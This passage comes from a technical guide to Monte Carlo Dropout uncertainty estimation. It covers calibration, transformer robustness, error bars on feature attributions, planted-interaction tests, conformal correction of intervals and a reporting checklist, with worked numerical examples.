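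How an analyst summarises the passes can matter as much as the method. For the tumour outline, Dropout gives an uncertainty for every point in the scan. When Mosquera Rojas and colleagues averaged these over the whole brain, the average was almost unrelated to the quality of the outline, presumably because most of the brain is easy to classify as healthy. When they averaged only over the predicted tumour, high uncertainty went with poor outlines.

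Müller and colleagues found that the best settings for calibration can differ from the best settings for ranking errors. In YOLOv8x, one of their detectors, random removal in the early layers gave the best calibration, while removal in the later layers gave the best error ranking. In another detector, RT-DETRx, they compared Dropout with stochastic depth using the same layers, rate and number of passes. Dropout gave slightly more accurate detections, but stochastic depth did better on both calibration and error ranking.

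The breast cancer study by Shen and colleagues shows how a ranking could help in a clinic. Their filter rejected roughly 48 samples, and the networks had graded half of those wrongly. If a pathologist graded all the rejected samples correctly, overall accuracy would rise from 80.8% to about 87%, compared with about 83% for 48 samples chosen at random.

The thresholds can be adjusted to how much time pathologists have. With less strict thresholds, the filter rejected 20.2% of the wrong gradings (about 16 samples) and 3.6% of the correct ones (about 12), so it caught fewer errors but wasted less of the pathologists' time. With the original thresholds, it caught every case in which the networks had graded a 3+ sample as 0, which is the most dangerous kind of error because the patient could miss out on treatment.

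Only part of the improvement in that study came from Dropout. Replacing one network with five raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.8% before the filter rejected anything.

### Transformers and language models

The medical networks kept most of their accuracy with Dropout on, at least at moderate rates, but not every network does. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) reports tests of 19 transformer language models with 100 passes per input. Leaving Dropout on severely reduced accuracy in 10 of them (53%). Models specialised for a particular task lost up to 24 percentage points. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

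A user could try to avoid the loss of accuracy by taking the prediction from a pass with Dropout off and using the passes with Dropout on only to estimate uncertainty. But if the thinned networks are much less accurate than the full one, their disagreement is weak evidence about how uncertain the full network's prediction is.

The damage also depended on the task. A high Dropout rate lowered accuracy by 27 points on memory tasks, but by only 1 point on reasoning tasks. Dropout weakens combinations of hidden units, and recalling a single fact may depend on many units at once, even though reasoning should require a model to combine more pieces of information. The models may also have been so poor at the reasoning tasks that they had little accuracy to lose. The paper's own interpretation is that memory tasks rely on stable internal representations, which Dropout disrupts.

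Uncertainty is also harder to measure for generated text. A classifier has a fixed list of answers, so its entropy is easy to calculate, but a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of sentences, many with the same meaning. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, notes that measuring uncertainty for generated text requires knowing the distribution over all possible sequences. It cites work that used Monte Carlo Dropout to draw samples in machine translation. It also cites ensembles and methods that put a distribution on the small set of weights that users adjust when they adapt a language model. One of these newer methods needs no retraining, so Dropout loses one of its main advantages.

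### Switching Dropout on after training

Users can get uncertainty estimates from a network already trained without Dropout by adding Dropout only at prediction time. *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) compares this method, called injection, with standard Monte Carlo Dropout on common regression datasets and on counting people in images of crowds. Injection could compete with the standard method, but only if the user rescaled the uncertainty suitably. The best scale depended on the goal, because calibration traded off against the probability that the model gave to the true outcomes.

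A small example shows why rescaling matters. Suppose two hidden units add up to a prediction of 10. They could contribute 5 each, or 60 and −50. With Dropout off, the two networks make the same prediction. With scaled masks at a rate of 0.1, the standard deviation of the predictions is about 2.4 for the first network and 26 for the second. Training with Dropout would discourage the second solution because its predictions vary so much between masks. Training without Dropout would not, so the spread depends partly on which of many equivalent solutions the training happened to reach.

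Rescaling by a single factor can correct the average size of the error bars but not their relative sizes. If 60 and −50 mostly cancel for some patients while others get 5 and 5, the error bars will still differ by a factor of 11 for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

When Müller and colleagues added Dropout and similar methods to detectors that were already trained, they had to retrain the modified layers of two of the detectors for 20 passes through the data. With minimal retraining, the detectors tolerated drop rates of only about 0.01, which the team considered too low to be practical.

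## What do Dropout error bars on an explanation show?

An analyst puts error bars on an explanation by computing an attribution score for every feature or pixel on each of T Dropout passes, then reporting, for each feature or pixel, the mean and spread of its scores across the passes.

Users hope that error bars will show which parts of an explanation they can trust. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that features whose scores vary little are consistently important, while the importance of the others changes from one version of the model to the next. It computes its uncertainty maps over an ensemble of Bayesian networks.

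### Wide error bars on a known function

The five-feature function f = x₁ + 5·x₂·x₃·x₄·x₅ shows how this reading can go wrong. In this example, every input is 1, and each feature's score is gradient times input, which multiplies the input by the rate at which the output changes with it. Each pass applies unscaled Input Dropout at a rate of 0.1. The score of x₁ is 1 on 90% of passes and 0 on the rest. The score of x₂ is 5 on the 66% of passes where all four inputs in the product survive, and 0 on the rest.

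| Feature | Dropout off | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard deviation / mean | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 33% | 1 | 1 |
| Each of x₂ to x₅ | 5 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 72% | 0 | 5 |

The scores of x₂ to x₅ vary more than that of x₁ because they require Dropout to keep four inputs instead of one. Neither spread reflects ignorance of the function, which is fully known. The usual reading would still treat x₁ as the reliable part of this explanation and the other four features as doubtful.

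The difference also depends on where Dropout acts. Suppose one hidden unit computes the product, another carries x₁, and Dropout acts only on these two units. The scores are then 4.5 ± 1.5 for x₂ and 0.9 ± 0.3 for x₁, so the relative spread is 33% for both.

### Are the stable pixels the important ones?

Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, reported percentiles instead of a standard deviation. They ran layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on 100 Dropout passes per image. LRP passes the output backwards through the layers and divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it. A pixel with a positive score in the 5th percentile map has a positive score on about 95% of passes or more, so the researchers consider this map a cautious explanation. In a photograph that the network classified as a castle, ordinary LRP also highlighted a lamppost, while the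 5th percentile map highlighted only the castle.

They then replaced pixels with random values, starting with the highest-scoring pixels, and measured how quickly the network's score for the right class fell. On 1,000 images of digits, the class score fell faster with the 5th percentile map than with ordinary LRP for about the first 12% of pixels replaced. They report a similar result on 300 photographs. So on these images, stability across masks helped find the pixels the network relied on most.

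The five-feature function would give the opposite result. Its 25th percentile scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for the rest, so an analyst would remove x₁ first, which would lower the output from 6 to 5. Removing x₂ first would lower it to 1. This problem may be smaller for images because their pixels are more redundant.

In a larger study, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, pasted handwritten digits onto random photographs, so that only the digit could matter to the right answer. They compared maps from Dropout with maps from 100 separately trained networks, using 10,000 test images. The table gives the share of the positive scores that fell on the digit, for which random maps get 25%:

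| Map | Dropout | Ensemble of 100 networks |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 99% | 100% |
| Average | 91% | 94% |
| 95th percentile | 87% | 77% |

An ordinary map with Dropout off reached 92%. Positive scores in the cautious map were therefore very likely to be on the digit, but that map missed much of the digit. When the team ranked all pixels by their 5th percentile under Dropout, a pixel on the digit outranked one in the background only 17% of the time. Presumably scores on the digit varied most in both directions, so their 5th percentile was often well below zero. Ranking by the 95th percentile instead raised the 17% to 86%.

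The cautious maps were also worse at locating cancer cells in images of lung tissue. On the same ranking measure, the 1st percentile map scored 0.60, an ordinary map 0.65 and the 99th percentile map 0.72, although results varied widely between images. A pathologist who ignored the unstable regions would have missed useful information.

Redundancy could explain this. Either drug E or drug F alone causes the full 10 units of harm, so both get a gradient-times-input score of 0 when Dropout is off, as they do under single removal. At a Dropout rate of 0.1, drug E scores 10 on the 9% of passes that keep it and drop F. Its median score is therefore 0, but its 95th percentile is 10. If any one group of cancer cells is enough for a diagnosis, a high percentile could likewise reveal groups that the median misses.

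An average map can also hide that a network has several ways of reaching the same answer. Bykov and colleagues sorted the maps for one image of a pair of trousers into seven clusters, each with a different pattern. For some explanation methods, including plain gradients, they prove that the average map correctly explains the average prediction. But the average map may not describe how any single thinned network works.

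The best-known medical example has much less evidence behind it. In *Uncertainty and interpretability in convolutional neural networks for semantic segmentation*, Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and Jenssen (2020) trained networks to outline polyps, growths that can develop into bowel cancer, in colonoscopy images. They explained one network with Guided Backpropagation, which traces gradients back to the pixels and sets negative values to zero at each layer. They ran 10 passes at a Dropout rate of 0.5 and calculated the standard deviation for each pixel.

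In one image, the network outlined the polyp correctly, but its explanation also highlighted an area near the left edge. The scores were stable on the polyp and unstable at the edge. In another image, the network missed the polyp and marked a large part of the colon instead, and none of the highlighted areas was stable. A doctor would want these patterns, but Wickstrøm and colleagues show them only in example images and do not count how often they occur. They also applied Dropout only in the first part of the decoder, the half of the network that turns extracted features into an outline, and not in the layers that extract those features.

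### Does the spread rise when a network knows less?

If the spread of the explanations measured how well founded they are, damaging the network should increase that spread. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye, 2024) describes two tests in which the spread should rise. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and the other trains a new network on shuffled labels.

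They applied the tests to a small network that predicts house prices in California. Besides Guided Backpropagation, they used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on random variations of the input. An ensemble passed both tests with both attribution methods. Dropout passed the random-weights test only with Guided Backpropagation and the shuffled-labels test only with LIME. In the paper's conclusion, they write that Dropout always passes, but their results for house prices contradict this.

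Dropout's apparent success on CIFAR-10 photographs is also doubtful, because on these images Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye measured how much the maps changed rather than whether the spread rose. They count both of their tests as passes for Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the input. In their example, the map of standard deviations became almost blank as they randomised the weights. Shuffling the labels hardly changed the map, which kept a similarity of 0.89 to the original, where 1 means identical.

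There is no strong reason to expect Dropout to pass. For a given network, the spread of the attribution scores depends on the function the network computes, the attribution method and the masks. A network with random weights may produce small outputs, and its scores will then vary little in absolute terms even though the explanation is worthless.

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, used eight measures to evaluate the variance of attributions on data about wine quality and handwritten digits. Among other things, they tested whether a controlled increase in epistemic uncertainty shows up in the scores of individual features. DropConnect, which removes single connections instead of whole units, did better than Dropout on most measures. They left out deep ensembles because of the computation required, so we cannot tell from this study whether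 either method comes close to one. They conclude that no single measure is enough to judge these attributions.

### Scores that vary together

Schiller and colleagues use the variance of a feature's scores to explain why the prediction is uncertain. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, show how this is connected to uncertainty about the explanation. They calculate the variance of each feature's scores across the networks in an ensemble, or across Dropout passes, and the covariance of each pair of features, which measures how far their scores rise and fall together. If the scores on each pass add up to the output, these variances and covariances add up to the variance of the prediction.

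Error bars on an explanation are then a breakdown of the error bar on the prediction. If the spread of the predictions comes from the Dropout masks rather than a lack of data, so does the spread of the explanation's scores.

Looking only at each feature's own variance leaves out the covariances. Gradient times input doesn't meet the condition in the five-feature example, because its scores add up to 21 when the output is 6. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero does. It gives 1 to x₁ and 1.25 to each of the others with Dropout off. At a rate of 0.1, the results are:

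- variance of the prediction: 5.73
- sum of the five features' own variances: 1.50, or 26%
- sum of the covariances among x₂ to x₅: 4.23, or 74%

The scores for x₂ to x₅, each 0.82 ± 0.59, all appear and vanish together, but an analyst who saw only these error bars might suppose that some passes rely on x₂ and others on x₃. Bley and colleagues summarize the variation by splitting each covariance equally between the two features involved. This attributes 1.41 of the variance to each of x₂ to x₅ and 0.09 to x₁, which add up to the full 5.73.

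### Four sources of spread

Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, separate the effects of changing the input, the network's weights and the settings of the attribution method. For a fixed input, four sources of spread matter when someone uses Dropout:

| Source | Does it vary across Dropout passes? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The masks | Yes | Passes with the weights fixed |
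| The fitted weights | No | Retraining, or an ensemble |
| The attribution method | Only if the method itself is random | Other methods, or repeated runs with one mask |
| The sampling of passes | Yes, but less as T grows | Repeating the procedure with new random masks |

People usually care about uncertainty in the fitted weights, since a different sample of patients or a different random start might have produced a different explanation. Dropout can miss much of this uncertainty. For example, doctors always prescribed drugs C and D together, so the data do not show how to divide the harm between them, but Dropout gives drug C's share a much narrower error bar than the exact posterior does.

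Retraining from several random starts can reveal this kind of ambiguity, but only if the starts differ enough. In a model with one weight per drug, each training step changes both weights by the same amount because the two drugs always appear together, so the difference between the weights never changes. If every network starts with both weights near zero, every network will divide the harm roughly equally, and the ensemble will look far too certain. Training on different samples of the same patients would not help. To separate the drugs' effects, the hospital would need data from patients who take only one of them.

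The attribution method can make an explanation look stable or unstable regardless of the network. Chiaburu and colleagues added small amounts of noise to the inputs of a network that predicts the fuel economy of cars. The explanations from Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients did not vary, probably because the network is piecewise linear, so its gradient changes only when the noise moves the input to another linear piece. LIME's explanations vary however small the noise is, because LIME relies on random sampling.

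In *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (2024), Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro divided the standard deviation by the mean, as in the five-feature table, and found low uncertainty for Guided Backpropagation. This may be partly because the method sets negative gradients to zero. Suppose a pixel contributes 6 through one hidden unit and −5 through another. At a Dropout rate of 0.1 with unscaled masks, its gradient-times-input score is 0.9 ± 2.3. Guided Backpropagation removes the negative part and gives 5.4 ± 1.8, which looks much more certain even though the network is the same. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) warns more generally that some methods produce convincing pictures that are insensitive to the model and the data.

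Which masks are sampled matters most when T is small. With 10 passes at a rate of 0.1, there is a 35% chance that no mask removes x₁ in the five-feature example, and the analyst would then report a score of 1 with no uncertainty. With 100 passes, the chance falls to about 1 in 38,000.

### What a stable map establishes

A map that is stable over many passes shows that one network's scores, under one attribution method, change little when units are removed at the chosen Dropout rate. This can help to separate the network's consistent patterns from noise in a single map. For example, some horse photographs in the Pascal VOC collection carry a watermark, which networks can learn to use as a shortcut. Bykov and colleagues trained a network on the collection and found that the watermark in a horse photograph had a positive score even in the 5th percentile map. This is good evidence that the network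 consistently relied on the watermark.

A stable map is not evidence that the watermark has anything to do with horses, and its stability doesn't reveal that the network has learned a shortcut. An ensemble might not reveal this either, because every network trained on the same photographs could learn the same shortcut. To find the problem, someone has to recognise the watermark in the map or test the network on photographs of horses without it.

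## How should Monte Carlo Dropout results be checked and reported?

Checking a Monte Carlo Dropout result starts with deciding what it is for, because a spread that works for one purpose can fail for another. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, trained networks to replace slow simulations of the air flowing over a car. All the training cars were fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. The team used 20 passes per car, with Dropout rates learned as in *Concrete Dropout*, and got these results:

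| Use | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking predictions by risk | Rank correlation between spread and error across points on a fastback (1 is perfect, 0 is useless) | 0.56 |
| Stating intervals | Share of true values inside the 95% intervals for fastbacks | 51% |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Probability that an unfamiliar car has a larger average spread than a fastback (0.5 is chance) | 0.45 for notchbacks, 0.65 for estate cars |

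An engineer could use this spread to decide which parts of a prediction to recheck. But the raw intervals would mislead her, and she could not tell from the spread that a car was a notchback.

If the decision depends on a total, the analyst should calculate the total on every pass and then measure the spread of those totals. Suppose a hospital wants to predict the total bed-days for 100 patients, and each patient's prediction has a standard deviation of 2.7 days. If every patient gets separate masks, the deviations partly cancel and the total has a standard deviation of 27 days. If the network's errors all go in the same direction, the correct standard deviation could be as high as 270 days. Using one mask for all 100 patients on each pass lets the spread of the totals reflect any variation the predictions share.

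### Record the set-up and vary the rate

The next step is to write down whether the network was trained with Dropout, which layers use it, how many units those layers have, and the dropout rate. Each of these can change the reported uncertainty even when the data stay the same.

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) compares several placements of Dropout in a network that divides images into regions. Dropout throughout the early half of the network gave higher uncertainty than Dropout just before the last layer, but was worse at finding errors (0.72 against 0.77, where 0.5 is chance). The best rate can also depend on the placement. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation via Monte-Carlo Frequency Dropout* (2025), higher rates worked better for liver tumours when Dropout acted on the early half of the network, and lower rates worked better when it acted on the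 later half.

The number of units matters because a small layer has little redundancy. Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, found that Monte Carlo Dropout worked well on DNA and RNA sequences but gave uncertain predictions for every cell when used to identify cell types. This may be because the cell classifier had only 10 units in each hidden layer and a dropout rate of 0.3, so each pass removed about three units per layer.

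The analyst should then repeat the analysis at several dropout rates. Changing the rate only at prediction time avoids retraining the network. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN, a geometric deep learning tracking pipeline* (2025) did this with a particle-tracking network trained at a rate of 10% and run at rates from 5% to 95%. The uncertainty kept the same order of magnitude at rates below 30%, and the paper concludes that the choice of rate does not matter.

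This conclusion is too strong for anyone who needs intervals. If a prediction adds up many units and the masks are scaled, its standard deviation is proportional to √(p/(1-p)), where p is the dropout rate. Raising the rate from 5% to 30% then makes the error bars almost three times as wide, even though they stay within one order of magnitude.

Changing the rate only at prediction time also misses its effect on training. If the network was trained with Dropout, retraining it at each rate is a more complete check. Five rates between 0.05 and 0.5 should be enough to show a trend. It is useful to report whether the conclusion changes with the rate. For example, a hospital could count how many of the 50 patients flagged for review at a rate of 0.1 are also flagged at 0.3.

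To choose one rate, the analyst should use validation data and a measure that fits the purpose. Some measures are poor guides, such as the "uncertainty accuracy" that Asgharnezhad and colleagues report alongside calibration error. It is the share of predictions that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. On their noisiest data, one search method raised it from 73.5% to 85.5%, while ordinary accuracy stayed at 92.5%. Even the higher score is below the 92.5% that a rule calling every prediction certain would have got. It helps to compare any such score with what a trivial rule would get.

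### Separate sampling error from bias

A finite number of passes gives only an estimate of the spread across masks. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, the relative error of a standard deviation from T passes is about

1 / √(2(T − 1))

This is 16% for 20 passes, 10% for 50 and 5% for 200. Halving the error takes about four times as many passes.

Joint effects can need more passes than this. Pim and Pryer give the sampling variance of the estimated variance for any distribution of outputs:

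[μ₄ − μ₂² · (T − 3)/(T − 1)] / T

Here μ₂ is the true variance across masks and μ₄ is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, which is large when a few passes differ greatly from the rest. For example, if a model multiplies four inputs and Dropout is applied to them at a rate of 0.5 with unscaled masks, only one pass in 16 keeps all four on average. By this formula, the standard deviation from 50 passes then has a relative error of about 26% instead of 10%. There is also a 4% chance that none of the 50 passes keeps all four inputs, and the analyst would then report zero uncertainty.

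Researchers often choose T by increasing it until the results stop changing. In the brain tumour study, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues found that the average uncertainty levelled off after 20 to 30 passes. But sampling errors largely cancel in an average over 236 patients, and the team note that they did not test whether the ranking of individual patients was stable. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a study of two-class classifiers, reports that using 50 or 500 passes instead of 200 made no significant difference to its results.

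The direct way to check a ranking is to run the whole procedure twice with new masks and compare the two lists. Tangsali and colleagues did something similar for the air flow around one wing section, comparing uncertainty maps from fewer passes with a map from 40. The rank correlation was 0.86 for 5 passes, 0.94 for 10 and 0.98 for 20. The 40 passes probably included the smaller samples, which would make these correlations slightly too high.

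Running more passes does not remove bias. At a Dropout rate of 0.1, the standard deviation for the patient on drugs A and B settles at 3.9 units as passes are added, no matter how well the data determine the harm.

### Plant effects of known order

An analyst can test whether a particular network and Dropout setting treat joint effects differently by adding effects of known order and equal strength to the data. The following design avoids the problems of the earlier experiments.

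1. Add seven columns of random values to the real inputs, each independently −1 or +1 with equal probability.
2. Add b·x₁ + b·x₂x₃ + b·x₄x₅x₆x₇ to the real outcome, with b about as large as the effects of interest.
3. Train one network on these data with the usual Dropout settings, and another without Dropout.
4. Switch Dropout off and measure how much of each effect the networks have learned. To do this for the pair, multiply each test prediction by x₂x₃ and average the results. The answer should be close to b.
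5. Switch Dropout on and calculate the feature scores. Then repeat the measurement in step 4 for many masks, applying each mask to the whole test set, and take the standard deviation for each effect.
6. Train several more networks on bootstrap resamples of the data, switch Dropout off, and take the standard deviation of each effect across these networks.

Using input values of −1 and +1 makes each product a pure interaction with variance b² and makes the data equally informative about all three effects. With inputs of 0 and 1, only one case in 16 would show the four-way effect. The rule planted in 20-NewsGroups has a similar flaw.

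The table gives results for a network that has learned all three effects perfectly. It assumes b = 1, unscaled Input Dropout at a rate of 0.1, and 10,000 training cases with a noise variance of 1. The bootstrap column also assumes a model that contains exactly the right terms.

| Planted effect | Dropout score of each feature | Standard deviation across masks | Standard deviation across bootstrap networks |
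|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| x₂x₃ | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| x₄x₅x₆x₇ | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.01 |

A real network will give messier figures, but the comparison shows where a problem comes from. If the measurements in step 4 fall with order only in the network trained with Dropout, Dropout training has weakened the joint effects. If both networks have learned the effects, and the spread across masks rises with order but the bootstrap spread doesn't, the masks cause the rise. If the bootstrap spread rises too, the joint effects are harder for the network to learn from this amount of data, and some extra uncertainty is justified.

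Five bootstrap networks are enough to tell a standard deviation of 0.48 from one of 0.01, but not 0.010 from 0.013, because a standard deviation estimated from five values has a relative error of about 35%. An existing deep ensemble can replace the bootstrap, but it may understate the uncertainty from having a limited sample, because all its networks were trained on the same data.

The same idea works for other kinds of input. Saran and colleagues planted short DNA patterns, each recognised by a particular protein, in random sequences. They used one pattern per sequence to study missing patterns and wrong labels. Making the label depend on two or four patterns together would test interactions.

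Passing the test does not guarantee reliable results on real features. Real features are often correlated, while the planted columns are independent of everything else, and a network may handle correlated and independent features differently.

### Correct the intervals on held-out data

Anyone who wants to state intervals should compare the spread with actual errors on data that played no part in training. The simplest correction multiplies every standard deviation by

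s = √(average of (error / standard deviation)²)

If errors are typically four times the reported standard deviation, s is about 4. Tangsali and colleagues calculated such factors from 100 set-aside fastbacks. For Monte Carlo Dropout, the factors were between 3.6 and 5.0. Applying them raised the coverage of the 95% intervals on other fastbacks from 51% to 95%.

These factors work less well on new kinds of input. The corrected intervals covered 93% of true values on both notchbacks and estate cars. On estate cars, the error in the predicted pressure was 18% larger than on fastbacks, but the spread was only 3% larger. On wings at steeper or shallower angles than any in the training data, the errors were about twice what the corrected standard deviations implied.

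Conformal prediction is a method that turns held-out errors into intervals without assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction. A hospital that wants 90% intervals for length of stay could apply it like this:

1. Set aside 99 patients whose data nobody used for training or tuning.
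2. For each of them, divide the size of the prediction error by the standard deviation across masks. A patient with a predicted stay of 10 days, a standard deviation of 2.5 and an actual stay of 14 days gets a score of 4/2.5 = 1.6.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 2.4.
4. For each new patient, report the prediction plus or minus 2.4 standard deviations. A prediction of 10 days with a standard deviation of 2.7 gives an interval from 3.5 to 16.5 days.

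The method works when all orderings of the 100 patients, including the new one, are equally likely (the patients are "exchangeable"). The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of ranking 90 or below. In that case, it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99 scores. In general, with n calibration cases, the hospital uses the score ranked 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

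Average coverage remains 90% even if the standard deviation is a poor measure of uncertainty, though the intervals will then be too wide for some patients and too narrow for others. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) proves that dividing by the Monte Carlo Dropout standard deviation preserves the coverage. The proof treats this standard deviation as a fixed function of the input, but in practice it varies with the masks. The argument still holds if every patient, old or new, gets fresh masks and the same number of passes.

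Another version, in *Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization* (2026), uses percentiles of the passes. It might start with the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles and move to more extreme percentiles until the intervals cover 90% of the held-out outcomes. This can fail if the passes agree too closely. In the photon study, where the spread was about a quarter of the typical error, even the full range of 200 passes would probably have covered no more than half of the outcomes.

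### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is about average coverage. Suppose 10% of patients take an unusual combination of drugs. Intervals that cover 63% of these patients and 93% of the others would still cover 90% overall. If Dropout reports too little uncertainty for a joint effect, coverage may be poor for the patients who have that effect, and the overall figure will not show it.

One remedy is to report coverage separately for the groups that matter. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty-Aware Virtual Sensing via Conformalized Neural Operators* (2025) similarly reports a failure rate, which measures local shortfalls, alongside coverage. The hospital could also calibrate each group separately if it chooses the groups in advance. For 90% intervals, each group needs at least nine calibration patients, and with exactly nine, the method has to use the largest score.

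The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) notes that coverage can differ noticeably from the target when the set is small. With 99 calibration patients, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%, so 87% would not be surprising. The standard deviation is about 9 points with nine patients and about 1 point with 999.

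Exchangeability fails if new patients differ systematically from the calibration patients, for example because the hospital has opened a new ward. It can also fail if the calibration data are also used to choose or adjust the model. *ToxLens* (2026), a system that predicts whether molecules are toxic, used the same validation data to choose the network, adjust its probabilities and calibrate the conformal sets. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee therefore doesn't strictly apply.

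### Check explanations with Dropout off

An explanation of a network in use should normally be computed with Dropout off, because the network makes its predictions with Dropout off. If the hospital instead uses the average of many Dropout passes as its prediction, the explanation should describe that average. An analyst can still report how the scores vary across masks, but should present that variation as a measure of how sensitive the scores are to removing units.

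Analysts should report feature scores alongside a measure of how the features interact. For two features, they can use the comparison from Zhang and colleagues: the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. In the function x₁ + 5·x₂·x₃·x₄·x₅, with all five features equal to 1 and the other three kept in place, this gives 6 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 5 for x₂ and x₃. For x₁ and x₂ it gives 6 − 5 − 1 + 0 = 0. The pair measure therefore identifies which features belong to the four-way group, but it doesn't show directly that the group has four members.

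The analyst should repeat the calculation with the other features missing, because some interactions, such as the one between drugs E and F, disappear when a third drug with the same effect is present. Forty features have 780 pairs, which may be too many to examine, but the ten highest-scoring features have only 45. This shortcut can miss features that score low because they matter only together, so it is best to choose the ten using more than one scoring method.

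Retraining then shows whether the explanation reflects the data. One check is to remove a group of supposedly important features, train a new network and see how much accuracy falls. Removing the whole group matters because other features may make up for a single missing one. A small fall does not prove that the original network did not use the group, since the new network may have learned to use correlated features instead.

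The analyst should also retrain the network on all the features without Dropout. If an interaction appears only in the new network and improves its predictions on test data, training with Dropout probably suppressed it. If the interaction doesn't improve those predictions, it may be spurious.

### What the alternatives cost

If Monte Carlo Dropout fails these checks, the main alternative is a deep ensemble. Tangsali and colleagues trained and stored five networks for their ensemble, which needed five passes per car, while Dropout needed one network and 20 passes. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains that an ensemble's training and storage requirements grow in proportion to the number of networks.

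Whether the ensemble or Monte Carlo Dropout takes less computation overall depends on the number of predictions. A training step takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes. The car networks trained for 100 rounds on 3,252 cars, so training four extra networks takes as much computation as about 3.9 million forward passes. The ensemble saves 15 passes on every prediction, so it would take less computation overall after about 260,000 predictions.

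Dropout saves less training time than it seems to if the analyst follows the advice to retrain at several rates. Trying five rates means training five networks, as many as in the ensemble. *Ribbon* (2026) includes extra training time when it compares ensembles and the bootstrap with other methods, and a fair comparison should also count the time spent tuning Dropout.

The number of passes can also be a misleading guide to computing time. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025) timed networks that predict energies and forces in groups of atoms. A five-member ensemble took 0.03 seconds on the test set. Two Bayesian networks with 20 random samples each took 0.64 and 0.71 seconds, more than 20 times as long for four times as many passes. The Bayesian networks did not use Monte Carlo Dropout, but they also need repeated passes.

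Monte Carlo Dropout can take less computation than the number of passes suggests. Everything before the first Dropout layer has the same value on every pass, so the computer has to calculate it only once. If the only Dropout layer is just before the last layer, 200 passes take little more computation than one, but the spread may then mostly reflect the size of the prediction.

Several other methods avoid training many networks:

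- The Laplace approximation fits a bell-shaped distribution around the weights of a trained network. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) notes that it needs no retraining, but that it is difficult to compute the Hessian, a very large table that describes how the error curves as the weights change.
- A Gaussian process suits problems with few inputs. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) recommends it for smooth functions of up to 10 or 20 inputs. The training cost grows with the cube of the number of cases, so twice the data takes eight times the computation.
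- Some methods need only one pass through one network, but their costs vary widely. In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026), an ordinary classifier of dog breeds took 36 seconds per round of training and 52 seconds to make its predictions. The paper's own method took 37 and 52 seconds, while one competitor needed 248 seconds per training round and another 264 seconds for the predictions.
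- *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) randomly switches the functions that the hidden units apply. It trains a single network but still needs repeated passes, so its costs are similar to those of Monte Carlo Dropout.

These timings come from different tasks and machines, so they can't be ranked. The alternatives need the same checks on held-out data. In the car study, the ensemble's raw 95% intervals covered only 68% of the true values.

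### A reporting checklist

A report based on Monte Carlo Dropout should state:

- the intended use, and the test that matches it
- whether training used Dropout, which layers it acted on, their width and the rate
- whether the masks were scaled, and what value replaced missing inputs
- the number of passes, and how much the results changed with new masks
- the range of rates tried, which data determined the final choice, and whether the conclusion depended on it
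- the results of the planted-interaction test, or a statement that nobody ran one
- coverage before and after any correction, the number of calibration cases, and coverage for important groups
- whether the uncertainty includes noise in the outcome or only the spread across masks
- for explanations, the scores with Dropout off, the interactions measured and the results of retraining
- the total cost, including tuning, beside that of at least one alternative
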